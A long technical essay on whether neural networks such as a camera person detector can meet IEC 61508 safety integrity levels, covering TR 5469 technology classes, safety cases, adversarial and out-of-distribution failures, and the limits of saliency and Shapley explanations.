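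At Levels A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before it goes into service, because a network that keeps adjusting its weights moves away from the version engineers tested. TR 5469 accepts that developers may be unable to fully explain a Class II model, so it does not make a full explanation a condition of admission. In such cases, it recommends that they evaluate and document how far people can interpret the model.

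SIL affects the classification indirectly, through the "necessary risk reduction" in the definition of Class II, rather than as one of the two axes. Under that definition, the same network could be Class II in a SIL 1 function and Class III in a SIL 3 function, because methods that are sufficient for SIL 1 may not be sufficient for the stricter SIL 3 target.

### The vessel and the camera in this scheme

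The vessel's pressure comparison illustrates Class I, although it is not AI. An engineer sets its one parameter by hand, and TR 5469 puts simple models with hand-set parameters in Class I. The comparison also makes the safety decision, so its full grade would be Level A1, Class I. A formula that estimates the pressure from the temperature using two coefficients fitted to data could get the same grade if engineers analysed and verified the coefficients after fitting.

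Even a neural network could be Class I in this job. If the logic solver reads the transmitter's signal as a 16-bit number, there are only 65,536 possible readings, so an engineer could run a small network on every one, plot the results and read off the pressure at which it trips. TR 5469 allows for this kind of case, in which people extract what a model has learned, validate it as engineering knowledge and then apply the existing standards. Nobody has a reason to replace one line of code with a network, but the example shows that using a neural network does not by itself determine the class.

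The person detector is also Level A1, and its parts fall into different classes. The program libraries that multiply and add are Class I. For the trained model, TR 5469 says only that deep learning models (networks with many layers) are "more likely" Class II or Class III. It says that parameters too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify are a major challenge. By its definition, the detector's model is Class II only if there are methods sufficient for SIL 2 (fewer than one miss in ten million approaches).

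The requirement is much looser if the machine stands behind a fence, somebody gets in by mistake once a year, and the function needs only SIL 1. SIL 1 then allows the function to fail in almost one entry out of ten. A network that misses one person in 1,000 would be well within that limit, and staged entries could provide some direct evidence of its miss rate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also makes no recommendation against AI at SIL 1, so admitting a network is easiest to defend in this case.

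### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

For technology that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 describes an AI system in three stages. Developers acquire data, they induce knowledge from it and from human expertise (this stage includes training), and the finished system processes inputs and generates outputs. In a learned function, a mistake in the data can do as much harm as a mistake in the code, so the stages are meant mainly to bring the data into the analysis, not to serve as a life cycle.

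For each stage, the developers define desirable properties. They relate each property to narrower topics, choose detailed methods to address those topics, and derive from the methods a criterion that the system must meet. The criteria have to be settled and confirmed during development. For the person detector, a small part of the result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Property | Topic | Method | Acceptance criterion |
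| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data acquisition | Completeness | Posture, clothing and lighting | Count the pictures of each combination | At least 1,000 of each |
| Knowledge induction | Robustness | Changes in brightness | Train on lighter and darker copies | Same decision after a 30% change |
| Processing | Dependable output | Uncertain scores | Estimate the uncertainty of each score | Stop the arm if it exceeds 5% |

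These criteria are specific enough for an assessor to check. But none of them mentions the limit of one in ten million, and meeting all three would not show that the network stays below it. A thousand pictures of kneeling workers make a miss less likely, but the table doesn't show by how much.

Finally, the developers make an overall acceptance argument by showing that the chosen criteria are consistent with a general principle for accepting risk. TR 5469 lists several such principles. ALARP requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

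The choice of principle can decide whether a network is admitted. If a watchman now stops the machine by hand and misses one person in 500, a network that misses one in 1,000 easily passes the GAMAB comparison but still falls far short of SIL 2.

### The safety case

A developer can present the acceptance argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. TR 5469 uses the broader term "assurance case". A prescriptive standard lets a developer claim a SIL after following its list of methods, whereas a safety case requires the developer to state the claim and explain why the evidence supports it. The IET and Thor Myklebust of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, propose safety cases for AI where the prescribed methods do not fit.

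For the person detector, the top claim could be "the function has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours". The developers would support it with narrower claims about the hardware, the operating domain, the network's misses within that domain, and what happens outside it. Each claim needs evidence, such as failure rates, test results or records of conditions on the factory floor. The developers should also state their assumptions in the case, including the rate of ten approaches an hour, because the argument fails if the real number is a hundred.

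A safety case can reveal where the difficulty is. Suppose that the computer and the switch that stops the arm have 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour between them, a tenth of the SIL 2 limit. That leaves 9 × 10⁻⁷ an hour for the network, or nine misses in 100 million approaches. Now suppose that one approach in 10,000 happens in conditions outside the operating domain, such as smoke or the glare of a welding torch, and that the network misses one person in 100 in those conditions. These approaches alone add

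10 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour,

which is ten times the limit for the whole function. Better test results inside the operating domain would not help. The developers would have to keep those conditions away from the machine, or stop the arm whenever they occur. If a separate detector recognised 99% of such cases and stopped the arm, their contribution would fall to 10⁻⁷, which fits.

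This flexibility makes safety cases harder to assess. An assessor can compare products by checking them against a list of prescribed methods, but every safety case has its own argument, which takes skill to judge. The developer who writes it also wants to conclude that the product is safe. In the example, the result depends heavily on the figure of one in 10,000, and a developer who has watched the floor for only a few weeks may believe in good faith that the figure is much lower. The safety case lets an assessor see and challenge this assumption, but it doesn't provide the missing observations.

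### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 brings the technology classes into the main standard. The British Standards Institution's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is the 2025 draft of Part 1, the general requirements, released for public comment. Its scope covers software of technology class I, and of class II "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", a planned technical specification that follows on from TR 5469. The scope sentence leaves out class III, so the draft would provide no way to admit a class III network to a safety function.

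A note in the BSI draft says that engineers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of class I, II or III, but a SIL 2 rating for a processor covers only the processor's own failures, not the network's misses. Buyers could easily mistake a safety-rated AI processor for a safety-rated network.

The draft of Part 3, on software, is worded differently. In BSI's copy, the scope item says that the document applies to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb or the condition about TS 22440. Someone could read this as admitting all three classes, but that reading is hard to defend because Part 3 also says that engineers must use it together with Part 1. The drafts also contain mismatched references. Part 1 cites clause 3.2.17 of Part 4 for one of the class definitions, but in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 that clause defines a way of checking the output of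 software tools. The difference between Parts 1 and 3 may be just an editing mistake, and IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 carries a warning that its text may change.

The final vote on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. Two days later, catalogue entries still listed both parts as in development, consistent with the early 2027 publication date in the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. According to IEC's summary of the final Part 1 (2026), the new scope clarifies the position of "artificial intelligence" by software technology class. The requirements on the newly clarified subjects are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to external guidance, so detailed rules for networks will have to come from elsewhere. The summary does not include the final scope sentence, so it is unclear whether class III is still excluded.

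IEC's summary of the final Part 3 (2026) does not mention AI among its main changes or list any change to the "not recommended" entry of 2010. Guidance on "data driven systems" is now in a separate annex from the guidance on data configuration, but the summary does not define the term or make clear whether it covers machine learning. Part 3 also has new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. These would matter for neural networks if Part 3 applied to them, because developers who retrain the person detector would need at least this testing.

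So the class II route depends on TS 22440, which has three parts. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. The status of Parts 1 and 2 is unclear. If IEC 61508 comes out with its 2025 wording before TS 22440 is complete, a manufacturer will be allowed to use a class II network but won't have the final requirements for it.

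### Whether Class II is the right label for a deep network

A model belongs in Class II only if existing methods are sufficient for the necessary risk reduction. The two sides disagree about whether such methods exist, so a developer who puts the person detector's model in Class II has already answered the disputed question. The classification depends as much on the available methods as on the network itself.

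Supporters of admission can point to many methods that can reduce misses. TR 5469 discusses careful data preparation, testing in simulation and in the real world, more robust training, combinations of different models, and monitoring in service. It is hard to work out how much these methods achieve together. Suppose that the detector misses one person in 1,000 and that four methods, each used alone, cut the misses by a factor of ten. If their effects multiply, the result is one miss in ten million, right at the SIL 2 limit. If all four catch the same people, for instance those in poor light who score just below the threshold, the result is one miss in 10,000, a thousand times too many. All four may miss the worker who scores 0.01. Without evidence about this overlap, a developer has no basis for calling the methods sufficient.

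Class III seems the more defensible starting point for a deep network in a SIL 2 or SIL 3 function with images as input. Assigning Class II is the stronger claim, and TR 5469 says that complex, incompletely defined environments create a new type of uncertainty "beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments". Not every deep network is Class III, however, because that class is tied to the time of publication and the same model may be Class II in an undemanding application.

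A finished TS 22440 could change practice before anyone resolves this question. If its committee agrees on methods, developers may treat compliance with them as proof that a network belongs in Class II. Assessors would then have the norms that the IET finds missing, and manufacturers would know what to prepare. Programmable controllers gained acceptance through standards in a similar way. But the committee's agreement would not change how often the camera misses a person, so its methods would still need evidence from networks in service or from tests that closely resemble service.

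## Why unusual inputs produce unexpected outputs

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training pictures, and constrains its output for other pictures only indirectly. If a new picture closely resembles many training pictures, its score will usually be close to theirs. If it resembles none of them, the network still calculates a score by extrapolating from whatever pattern its weights contain, and that score is reliable only if the pattern still holds for the new picture.

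### Extrapolation

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simple networks on curves such as a parabola and a cosine, then looked at the outputs beyond the range of the training data. The outputs followed a nearly straight line almost immediately outside that range, regardless of the true curve's shape. In every case, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs.

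The cause is the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative total with zero. A ReLU's output is flat on one side of a point and a sloping line on the other. Far enough from the data, no unit changes sides any more, so the network's output is a sum of straight lines, which is also a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved for very wide two-layer networks that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of one over the distance. Their experiments showed the same behaviour in networks of other widths and depths, often close to the training data.

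Suppose a network estimates the pressure in a steam boiler from the temperature, and its training data covers 100 to 150 °C. Steam pressure rises increasingly steeply with temperature, from about 4.8 bar at 150 °C to 15.5 bar at 200 °C. If the network extrapolates in a straight line from the slope it learned at 150 °C, its estimate at 200 °C will be about 11 bar. A valve that should close at a safety limit of 13 bar would then stay open.

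Straight-line extrapolation does no harm if the true relationship is also straight. Even then, Xu and colleagues' proof that the network learns the relationship assumes that the training data extend in every direction. When they held one input constant during training, the errors outside the data became much larger. Many recent networks use smoother units than ReLUs, and their behaviour far from the data is harder to predict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes one such unit, the GELU, whose output flattens out on one side. The measured output of a network of GELUs nevertheless kept growing on both sides.

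A camera picture can't go outside the network's input range in this simple way, because every pixel value stays between 0 and 255. The picture of the kneeling worker in the grey coat contains only ordinary pixel values, but in a combination that the training pictures did not include. The straight-line results come from simple networks with few inputs, so they can't be used to predict the network's score for that picture. They do show that a network can fit its training data closely and still be wrong just outside the range of that data.

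### How small changes add up

A network can also misjudge a picture that looks the same to a person as one it gets right. If somebody has altered the picture on purpose to cause the error, researchers call it an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how this could happen with the arithmetic of a single unit. If x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and η the list of changes, then

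w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

so the unit's total shifts by w · η. To make the shift as large as possible without changing any input by more than ε, an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. All the contributions then push the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the shift is εmn. For 10,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.01 in size and changes of 0.01, that is

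0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

If a pixel's brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of its 255 steps, which few people would notice.

A network like the camera's typically converts its last total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). A total of 0.5 gives a score of 0.62 and a total of −0.5 gives 0.38, so a shift of 1 in the total can determine whether the arm stops or keeps running. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes an example where changing every input by 0.5 raises the score from 12% to 82%, which corresponds to a shift of about 3.5 in the total. With the 10,000 inputs above, changing each one by 0.035 would produce the same shift.

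In a network with many layers, the attacker must first work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Training already calculates how the error changes with each weight, and much the same calculation shows how it changes with each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that increased the error. A change of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a leading image network at the time, classify a photograph differently. They also found that different networks, even those trained on different data, often misclassify the same altered picture, so two different networks cannot be relied on to make independent errors.

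Researchers still dispute whether this arithmetic is the real cause in deep networks. The arithmetic assumes that the network's output follows a straight line between the original picture and the altered one, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes another theory, that networks rely on faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help to predict the label. In support of this theory, researchers have trained a working classifier only on adversarial examples. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, partly attributes the vulnerability to the network's last layer. Replacing that layer with a simpler comparison of distances made the network less vulnerable, but also worse at telling categories apart.

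Each of these theories may be partly right. The arithmetic proves that tiny input changes can be enough to produce an unexpected output in a linear model, but an engineer who wants to remove this weakness from a deep network still doesn't know which cause to address.

### Random, natural and worst-case disturbances

Random noise from a camera's sensor has far less effect than a deliberate alteration, because most of it cancels out. If each of the 10,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 at random, about half the contributions raise the total and half lower it. The typical shift is then 0.01, compared with 1 for the deliberate alteration. Training on random noise therefore gives little protection against deliberate alterations. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network this way, it still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples wrong.

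Natural disturbances such as shadow, fog or a dirty lens lie between these extremes. Nobody has aimed them at the network's weights, but they do not cancel like noise either, because they change many pixels in the same direction and by much more than 0.01. Suppose that the positive weights slightly outweigh the negative ones, so that the average weight, counting signs, is 0.001. If a lamp fails and every pixel gets darker by 0.2, the total falls by

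0.2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 2.

A network that gives a worker a detection score of 0.82 in good light may give the same worker 0.38 in bad light, which is too low to stop the robot arm. A network that resists every tiny malicious change to its input may still fail in bad light, and vice versa.

### Confidence far from the training data

Engineers could cope with many of these errors if the network's confidence fell whenever a picture was unfamiliar, because the machine could then stop. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of ReLU networks instead rises for inputs far enough from that data.

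A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs follow straight lines. Someone who starts at the origin and keeps going in one direction crosses some of these regions, but eventually enters one that extends forever. From there on, the total for each category (such as "person" or "pallet") grows or shrinks at a constant rate. The category with the highest rate pulls ahead, and its lead grows without limit. The network's confidence in category k is

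e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

where the f's are the totals, so it depends only on the differences between them. With two categories, a lead of 1 gives 73% confidence, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The theorem states that for almost every input x, the confidence in some category approaches 100% as x is multiplied by a larger and larger number. It requires that no two categories have exactly the same slopes in the outermost region, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very weak condition. Rescaling the confidences afterwards, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help, because the limit is still 100%.

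The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kind, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on blurred random noise, although the house numbers and noise belong to none of the ten categories.

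They then trained a similar network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Its average confidence on noise fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories, and the training did not increase its errors on ordinary test photographs. But its confidence on photographs of classrooms was 75%, compared with 74% without this training. The worker in the grey coat is much more like an unfamiliar photograph than like noise.

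*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later offered a remedy with a proof. It adds an extra category that receives most of the confidence when an input is far from the training data. For the person detector, this category could mean "stop the arm". The guarantee covers only distant inputs, though, and a person in unusual clothes on a familiar factory floor may not be mathematically distant from the training data.

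### Incidental features

Some failures arise because the network has learned the wrong feature from pictures that all have something in common. The orange vests in the training pictures are an example, and a toy calculation shows how they can take over. Let the network have only two inputs, one for orange colour, which is 3 when there is a vest, and one for a human outline, which is 1 when there is a person. The score is

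score = a × colour + b × outline.

Every person in the training pictures wears a vest, and the other pictures contain neither vests nor people. Any weights a for the vest and b for the outline that satisfy 3a + b = 1 therefore give perfect scores on these pictures. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so starting from zero, a grows three times as fast as b. Training ends with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the vest contributes 0.9 to the score and the outline 0.1. As a result, the machine does not stop for a worker in a grey coat, who scores 0.1, but it does stop for an orange traffic cone, which scores 0.9.

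Testing on held-back pictures from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because everyone in those wears a vest too. If the developers add pictures of people in other clothes, only the correct weights, a = 0 and b = 1, fit the data. This is easy once somebody has thought of the vests, but a real collection of pictures contains many such coincidences. Xu and colleagues give the example of training pictures that show camels only in deserts, and connect it to their proof because the combination of a camel with another background is missing.

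Goldman and Tsotsos describe a network that detects ships by the water around them. They also point out that people pose differently when they know they are being photographed, so developers of a person detector might easily collect thousands of pictures of colleagues walking towards the machine upright and alert. They also cite a finding that classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did much worse on new test pictures, even though researchers had collected these in the same way as the originals.

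Relying on an incidental feature is not always a mistake. If the owner requires everyone on the floor to wear an orange vest, a detector that relies on vests may work very well inside its operating domain. But its safety then depends on people following that rule, and the developers may not know this until a visitor breaks the rule.

### Unusual inputs in service

Myklebust and colleagues list several ways the inputs can change after a network goes into operation. The table gives an example of each for the person detector.

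| Type | Example at the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Rare event | A worker carries a large sheet of cardboard that hides everything but the feet |
| Drifting data | Over two years the floor paint fades and the vests lose their colour |
| Changed sensor | A technician fits a new camera with a different resolution |
| Missing data | A faulty cable leaves the lower third of each picture black |
| Deliberate attack | Somebody wears a printed pattern designed to lower the score |

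Missing data is the easiest of these for conventional equipment to detect, because a simple program can recognise a black area. A changed sensor can affect every picture at once, but the owner knows when it changed and can repeat the tests before restarting the machine. The same applies to a software update that compresses the pictures differently, if someone tells the people responsible for the detector.

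Drift is more dangerous because nothing marks its beginning. The network might miss slightly more people every month, so a failure rate measured in the first year would increasingly understate the actual rate. Rare events are hard to list in advance, and public roads have many more of them than a factory floor does. One was a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, whom an automated test car struck and killed in 2018.

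Deliberate attacks do not occur at a natural rate. An attacker who finds a pattern that works can use it every day, so engineers cannot estimate the risk by multiplying a small probability that the picture appears by a small probability of a miss. They have to prevent the attack or make the network resist it. Run-time monitors are used to detect unusual inputs in service, but they have limits.

### What the best networks achieve

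In 2014, the digit-recognition network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, and training on such examples reduced this to 17.9%. Later attacks are stronger, so RobustBench, the best-known benchmark for worst-case disturbance, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The attacks search for a change to a picture, within a fixed limit, that makes the network misclassify it. The benchmark counts a picture as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

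*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 RobustBench models in July 2026. The best ImageNet model classified 78.80% of pictures correctly before the attacks and 62.12% when attacks could change every pixel by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. For CIFAR-10, the best figures were 93.6% before the attacks and 75.28% with changes of up to 8 steps. The newest models on the list date from 2024, so these results may understate what is possible now.

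In the survey, models trained for this robustness are also less accurate on undisturbed pictures. The best ImageNet model without such training gets 91.0% of them right, about 12 percentage points more than the most robust one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the robust ImageNet models still score 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same design. In a factory where attacks are unlikely, a more robust detector could therefore miss more people overall.

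A network that resists one kind of disturbance also may not resist another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench models under several kinds of limit on the total change to an image, to expose failures that tests that limit the change to each pixel can miss. Bunzel warns that results may differ again on naturally disturbed images.

ImageNet-C is a common benchmark for testing image classifiers on ordinary disturbances. A program adds noise, blur, fog, snow and other disturbances to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. These changes are closer to a shadow or a dirty lens than to an attack, because the program doesn't search for the worst change to each picture. However, simulated fog only approximates real fog.

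### The error rates beside the safety integrity levels

| Measure | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Best ordinary network, undisturbed ImageNet pictures | 9% of pictures |
| Best RobustBench model, ImageNet under attack | 38% of pictures |
| SIL 1, rare demands | fewer than 10% of demands |
| SIL 2, rare demands | fewer than 1% of demands |
| SIL 2, machine with ten approaches an hour | fewer than 0.00001% of approaches |

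The first two rows of this table and the last three measure different things. A benchmark measures errors per picture, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per demand or per hour. The camera takes many similar pictures during one approach. The detector's task is also easier than ImageNet's, and some of its errors would be spurious trips, which do not count as dangerous failures.

Benchmarks also disturb every picture, whereas fog or blur may affect few pictures in service. A worst-case score measures performance when an attacker is always present. To calculate a failure rate in service, engineers must multiply the error rate on disturbed pictures by how often the disturbance occurs. Suppose the detector missed 10% of people in disturbed pictures and nobody in other pictures. That 10% is close to the best ordinary network's error rate on undisturbed ImageNet pictures. The detector would meet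 the last line of the table only if disturbances affected no more than about one approach in a million, which at ten approaches an hour is one in about eleven years of continuous running.

Detecting people from a fixed camera might be 1,000 times easier than sorting ImageNet photographs. If so, a network could meet SIL 2 even if disturbances affected one approach in 1,000, or one every 100 hours. An owner might keep them that rare with good lighting and a clean lens. The benchmarks therefore do not rule out a network meeting SIL 2. But no benchmark result establishes the factor of 1,000, so the developers would have to demonstrate it for their own machine. Benchmark pictures also leave out some of the rare events that happen on a real floor, which makes the real task harder in that respect.

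### Ordinary software also fails on rare inputs

Ordinary programs can fail suddenly too. Suppose the vessel's program stores the pressure in millibars as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. The trip limit is 30 bar, and the program works correctly for years because the pressure always rises slowly enough for it to take a reading between 30 and 32.7 bar. One day the pressure jumps to 33 bar between two readings. The stored value overflows to about minus 32.5 bar, and the valve stays open.

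One advantage of a ReLU network over this program is that its outputs are continuous, so a small enough change in the picture always produces a small change in the score. The program's overflow turns a very high pressure into a very low one in a single step. The risk of sudden jumps in output is therefore a poor reason to prefer ordinary software.

Engineers can trace the overflow to one line of code and see from it that the fault affects only readings above 32,767 millibars. They can search the rest of the program for the same mistake, switch to a larger number format without changing anything else, and test readings on both sides of the old limit.

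When the camera misses the kneeling worker in the grey coat, engineers know one picture on which the network fails. They can brighten the coat step by step until the score passes 0.5, which shows how bright it must be for the network to detect the worker. But this tests only one kind of change. The picture has 921,600 values that can vary, and the brightness needed will be different for another posture or lamp. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all small changes to one picture, but it doesn't cover a different worker. If the developers retrain the network, they may remove this miss and create others, which they can't find by reading the code.

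This contrast holds for the short, restricted programs that the safety standards call for. A large program with many parts running at once can also contain faults that nobody finds for years, and using such a program to control the shutdown valve would raise much the same objection.

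## Whether an unexpected output can be explained

Engineers need to explain a failure so they can predict when it will recur, remove its cause, and show that the repair has broken nothing else.

### Repairing the vessel's program

Suppose the vessel's program reads the pressure every 100 milliseconds. To smooth out electrical noise, it compares the average of the last eight readings with the limit of 30 bar. The programmer has overlooked that the memory for these readings contains zeros after a restart. The logic solver restarts while the pressure is 32 bar. The first average is only 4 bar (one reading of 32 and seven zeros), and the average doesn't exceed 30 bar until the eighth reading, 700 milliseconds after the first, although the specification allows only 500.

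An engineer who reads the code can find those zeros and work out when they matter. After k readings at a pressure of p bar, the average is k × p / 8. The trip therefore comes too late at any pressure between 30 and 40 bar but in time above 40, and the zeros no longer affect it after eight readings.

The engineer can fix the fault by having the program fill all eight places with the first reading. From the eighth reading on, the old and new programs do the same arithmetic, so the engineer can focus the new tests on the first seven readings. Searching the program for the memory's name shows whether any other part uses it.

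### Repairing the camera's network

The developers of the person detector can reproduce the kneeling worker's score of 0.01 every time, but they don't know whether the grey coat, the posture, the lighting or some combination caused it. They therefore can't predict whom the network will miss next. The usual fix is to collect more pictures of kneeling people and grey coats and retrain the network.

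This repair is not local, and a network with a single unit is enough to show why. Let x be the pixel values of the missed picture and let the score be the weighted sum w · x. To raise the score from 0.01 to 0.61, training increases each weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. The score of any other picture z then changes by

0.6 × (x · z) / (x · x).

Pixel values are never negative, so almost every other score rises too. In this example, all pictures have the same overall brightness, and we call the fraction in this formula the overlap between two pictures. The score of a grey pallet with an overlap of 0.5 rises from 0.25 to 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the machine now stops for it. If training then lowers the pallet's score by 0.3, the kneeling worker's score falls by half as much, to 0.46, which is below the threshold. Another worker, who scored 0.52 before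 both changes, has an overlap of 0.05 with the kneeling worker and 0.2 with the pallet. His score rises by 0.03 and then falls by 0.06, to 0.49, so the machine no longer stops for him.

Training repeats such steps until the scores of the training pictures are correct. If the second worker's picture is not among them, training does not correct its score. In a deep network, the overlap depends on the activity inside the network rather than on the raw pixels, but a small training step still shifts the scores of other pictures.

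Researchers are also developing ways to edit one part of a network without changing the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods along with other work on network internals. To make such an edit, the developers would first have to know which part caused the miss.

### Gradient maps

A gradient map assigns each pixel a number for how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Attackers use the same calculation to find the most damaging small change. The map can be displayed as an image that is bright where the score is sensitive to the pixel's value, and the developers would hope to see either the coat or the posture stand out.

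*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one feature. But putting an orange vest on a worker is a large change. Suppose that a unit that responds to human outlines has a total of −2 for the missed picture. Its output is zero and stays zero when the coat gets slightly brighter, so the unit adds nothing to the map, even though a coat bright enough to raise the total by 3 would have switched it on. The map can therefore be blank at the part of the picture that caused the miss.

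Researchers later developed several methods intended to improve on this. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative contributions on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive images. All these images are called saliency maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. That network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a network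 trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixel values (whether a pixel counted for or against the bird) became unrelated to the original signs almost at once.

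A developer could thus look at a guided backpropagation map of the missed worker, see the outline of the coat, and blame the coat, although a network with random weights might have given the same map. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the task. In tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks.

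Passing the tests is weak evidence, because it shows only that a map depends on the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to object detectors, the kind of network closest to the one above the machine. The developers could therefore at least rule out methods that fail on their own detector.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are features of the picture, and the winnings are the difference between its score and that of a baseline picture. The share of feature i is

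φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. In words, the method adds the features in every possible order and averages how much feature i raises the score when its turn comes.

Let the features be an orange vest and an upright posture, and let the baseline be a kneeling worker in a grey coat. Two imaginary networks give these scores:

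| Worker | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kneeling, grey coat | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Kneeling, orange vest | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Upright, grey coat | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Upright, orange vest | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the upright worker in the vest, the vest's share in network A is the average of 0.45 − 0.10 and 0.90 − 0.25, which is 0.5. The posture's share is the average of 0.25 − 0.10 and 0.90 − 0.45, which is 0.3. The two shares add up to the full difference of 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.5 and 0.3 for network B. Yet network A detects a worker only if he is upright and in a vest, while either is enough for network B. A developer who knew only the Shapley values couldn't tell which of the two networks was running the machine.

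Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It covers every method whose shares add up to the full difference and which treats features separately when the model does. Both SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients meet these conditions. For any two ways an output might respond to a feature near a given example, there are two models, one responding each way, in which the feature receives the same share. The shares alone therefore cannot guarantee a better-than-chance guess about which way the output responds. The proof assumes that the model could be any of a rich family, which includes ordinary neural networks.

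Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about all possible networks might not matter for the ones people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and used five methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on the images.

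The image experiments examined single pixels, but an engineer would want to know about a whole coat, so attributing the score to groups of pixels may work better. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, but also proves a positive result for attribution to groups. Someone still has to choose groups that match the real cause, which is unknown when a miss is unexplained.

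### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the cruder approach of changing the feature and running the network again. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the inputs. By their formula, five runs are enough to find out, with at least 90% certainty, whether a 5% change in one feature can shift the output by more than 1%. For ten features varied together, they give about 20,000 runs. At that rate of growth, twenty features would take around 190 million runs, and the camera's picture has 921,600 values.

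A counterfactual explanation uses such runs to find a change that would have reversed the decision. For the kneeling worker in network B, one counterfactual is that the machine would have stopped if the worker had worn an orange vest. In network A, a vest alone would not have been enough. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the two networks where Shapley values don't, and each is a fact about the network that anyone can check.

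Counterfactuals also explain only individual cases. The smallest change to a picture that reverses the network's decision is often an adversarial one, so developers have to restrict the search to realistic changes, such as those in clothing and light. The result then holds for one worker in one posture. It may suggest a cause, which developers can test on more pictures, but it doesn't show how widely that cause applies.

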